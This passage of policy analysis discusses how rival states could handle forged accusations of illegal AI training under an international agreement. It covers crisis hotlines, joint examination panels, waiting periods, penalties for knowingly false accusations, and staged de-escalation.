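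A crisis channel between governments also needs someone to answer it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts and emergency procedures could help the two countries clarify facts early in a crisis. The new US–China incident channel could do this if both governments staff it.

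Private notice can't help if the forger publishes the file first, as happened in Qatar. A state can prepare for that by warning others what to expect. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine warned of fake videos of its leaders. When a fake video appeared of President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender, his office disowned it immediately, according to Byman and colleagues.

Joint examination would let experts from both rivals test the same originals. It could also expose a forger who had sent each government a file accusing the other. The experts might notice a shared template or spelling mistake only by comparing the two files. Johnson describes a similar trick with cyberattacks, in which a third party carries out an attack and two states blame each other for it.

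A panel with experts from only the two rival states may deadlock. In 2010 a critic of the New START nuclear treaty, writing for the Hudson Institute, objected that its disputes commission had only American and Russian members, so Russia could deny a violation and no outsider could impose a different reading of the treaty. Including experts from other countries would make a baseless denial more damaging to the government that made it, though neither government would have to accept the panel's finding. Schelling also proposed keeping observers on standby, whom a state could invite in during a crisis to see the facts and report home. He expected that governments in an emergency might accept scrutiny they would normally refuse.

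Rivals could also agree on a **waiting period** between notice and any attack. Kahn recommended measures "to make waiting safe". In a training dispute, the most useful measure would be to temporarily halt the chips named in the accusation, since an accuser will not wait ten days for a run that could finish in two days. The MIRI draft's emergency exception lets a state act at once, which would defeat the waiting period in the very cases where a forger wants a quick attack. The parties could narrow the exception by requiring at least one confirming record from somebody other than the file's source, and that record would have to cover the training itself, not just the building.

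They should also agree in advance on how to return to normal. Schelling warned that when two countries have put their forces on alert, neither wants to stand down first. Two AI rivals that had put their forces on alert and closed their data centers to inspectors might have the same difficulty. They could follow a timetable for reopening the sites and standing down their forces in matching steps.

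**Penalties for knowingly false accusations** are harder to design. Penalizing every wrong accusation would discourage honest ones, and the Examiner can rarely prove what an accuser knew. The parties could instead penalize conduct that leaves evidence, such as altering an item, concealing an internal report of doubts about it, or refusing to say where it came from after the Examiner has shown it is forged. An offending state might lose its right to request urgent inspections for a year and have to pay for the time the chips stood idle.

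These rules would encourage accusers to check a file before presenting it. They would do little to deter a third state outside the agreement, which could expect to remain unidentified until long after the crisis.
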